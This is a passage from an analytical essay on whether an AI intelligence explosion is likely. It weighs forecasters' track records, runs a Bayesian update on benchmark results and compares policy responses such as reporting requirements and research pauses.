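If the chance of an explosion is 5 percent and preparation would prevent a tenth of the damage, it is worth spending up to 0.5 percent of D on preparation. If the chance is one in 10,000, the limit falls to 0.001 percent. Either limit could justify a great deal of spending if D is large enough, but the second is 500 times smaller. Someone who says only that an explosion can't be ruled out hasn't given a value for *p*.

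The measures also differ greatly in their downsides. Reporting has fairly small ones and would help governments estimate *p*, so even a sceptic has reason to support it. Slowing AI research could do much more harm. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the doomers' argument sounds much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity". AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help others develop vaccines, so a delay would harm people too. The benefits of AI may not outweigh its risks, but postponing them is still a downside of a pause. Chan and colleagues accept that delay has downsides, and they warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research by slowing every company except its favourite.

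The authors' eminence adds something to the argument, though less than news coverage might suggest. By Clarke's law, Hinton, a distinguished scientist of 78, is almost certainly right that an explosion is possible, but the value of r doesn't depend on who signs the paper. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the media assume the people who build AI must know best, and that they put critics in a "sceptics box". That complaint is fair when applied to interviews, but it doesn't rebut the published calculations, which critics can check for themselves.

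### The forecasting record

If research were completely unpredictable, nobody could forecast AI progress better than anyone else, but the record suggests that some people can, at least over a few years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts in the same tournament gave it 8.6 percent, and AI achieved such a score in July 2025.

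One such surprise doesn't show that superforecasters are badly calibrated. Someone who gives a 2.3 percent chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. But the result does favour people who had thought it more likely. Earlier in 2022, Christiano had publicly put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky had put it above 16 percent. Yudkowsky's estimate was therefore more than twice Christiano's and at least about seven times the superforecasters'.

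Cotra has also been too cautious. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, she called her forecasts "much too conservative" and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure a horizon that long.

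*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The scenario, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, has AI take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for 2025 through 2027 would take until about August 2029, though the scenario's date may still prove right. Before the grading, they had already moved their own estimates back towards 2030 or later, but they brought them forward again later in 2026.

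Williams adds that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about AI up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. That is more impressive than a good one-year forecast, although people comparing a story with later events have some freedom to decide what counts as a match.

Kurzweil's record looks very different depending on who grades it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about the year 2009, and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, and they rated about 42 percent true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019 from the same book, the volunteers judged more than half of them false, so the forecasts got worse as they reached further ahead. Still, Kurzweil deserves credit for predicting human-level AI by 2029, a date that many researchers once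 thought absurdly early and that is now close to Patel's forecast.

### From benchmarks to endpoints

A good record on benchmarks lends some support to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and Bayes's rule can show how much. Suppose someone in 2022 is considering three views: AI will progress slowly, it will progress fast without an explosion (as Naam now expects), or it will progress fast and then undergo an intelligence explosion. Suppose also that an AI gold medal by 2025 has a 2.3 percent chance under the slow view and a 16 percent chance under either fast view.

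| View | Probability before the medal | Chance of the medal on this view | Probability after the medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 2.3% | 18% |
| Fast progress, no explosion | 30% | 16% | 62% |
| Fast progress, then an explosion | 10% | 16% | 21% |

The probability of an explosion doubles, so any critic who says benchmark results have no bearing on it is wrong. But an explosion is still a third as likely as fast progress without one, as it was before the medal. More such successes could rule out the slow view without ever raising the probability of an explosion above 25 percent. To go higher, the person would need evidence that distinguishes between the two fast views, such as a measurement of whether the pace keeps rising.

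Cotra treats the two kinds of forecast separately. The February result led her to quadruple her time-horizon forecast, but her probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year stayed at about 10 percent. Other forecasters had told her that this seemed high, and the new result only persuaded her that it was reasonable. She thinks full automation would also require progress in research judgement and creativity, where AI still seemed worse than people.

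Cotra does suggest a reason why skill at measured tasks might carry further than one would expect. People usually divide a year-long project into shorter tasks, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by assigning the pieces to copies of itself. She doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. If it worked for research, though, the gap between doing well on benchmarks and being able to do research would be smaller than critics suppose.

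Another surprise came in November 2026, when a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Williams writes that others have independently verified the proof, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published at about the same time, calls the claim unverified. A valid proof would be further strong evidence against slow progress. It would help less in choosing between the two fast views, because both imply that AI will do well in a field where a computer can check the answers.

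In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the writer Scott Alexander criticizes Pinker's forecasting record, saying that Pinker has doubted at each stage since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. That record counts against Pinker's doubts about the next model. It has less bearing on another of his objections, that intelligence can't replace observation and experiment, because that objection doesn't depend on how well he predicted the abilities of chatbots.

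Alexander also argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. A rising series can approach a limit without reaching it, as Chalmers's example of shrinking gains showed, so Alexander must assume that the gains stay large enough. Progress over the past few years makes that assumption reasonable for human-level ability, but it gives much less support to an explosion, which requires the gains to keep coming faster.

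### Speed, scale and direction

The philosopher Williams describes himself as broadly sympathetic to scepticism about imminent superintelligence. But he argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that people who predict it are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than they expect, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the transformation of society more gradual. The arguments don't show that they are wrong about the direction AI is heading. Williams knows of no sceptical argument that settles the matter, so he thinks sceptics should allow that these predictions may be right, and that collective decisions should take that possibility into account.

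In his introduction to Naam's article, Noah Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. He doubts that the question matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an explosion happens in 2027.

Some sceptics would not accept even the direction of the forecast. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to superintelligence. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, AI can advance quickly in some and hardly at all in others.

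Naam accepts the direction and expects "incredibly rapid AI progress", but he can answer that an intelligence explosion is by definition a claim about speed, so someone who is wrong about the speed is wrong about the explosion, however much AI improves. Speed also affects what governments should do. If a year's progress could soon take five weeks, they need to already have the power to pause research when that happens, but if it will still take most of a year, they can first collect the data that Chan and colleagues ask for. Bhabha may have been right about the direction of fusion research in 1955, but a country that had closed its coal mines because of his forecast would have run short of electricity.
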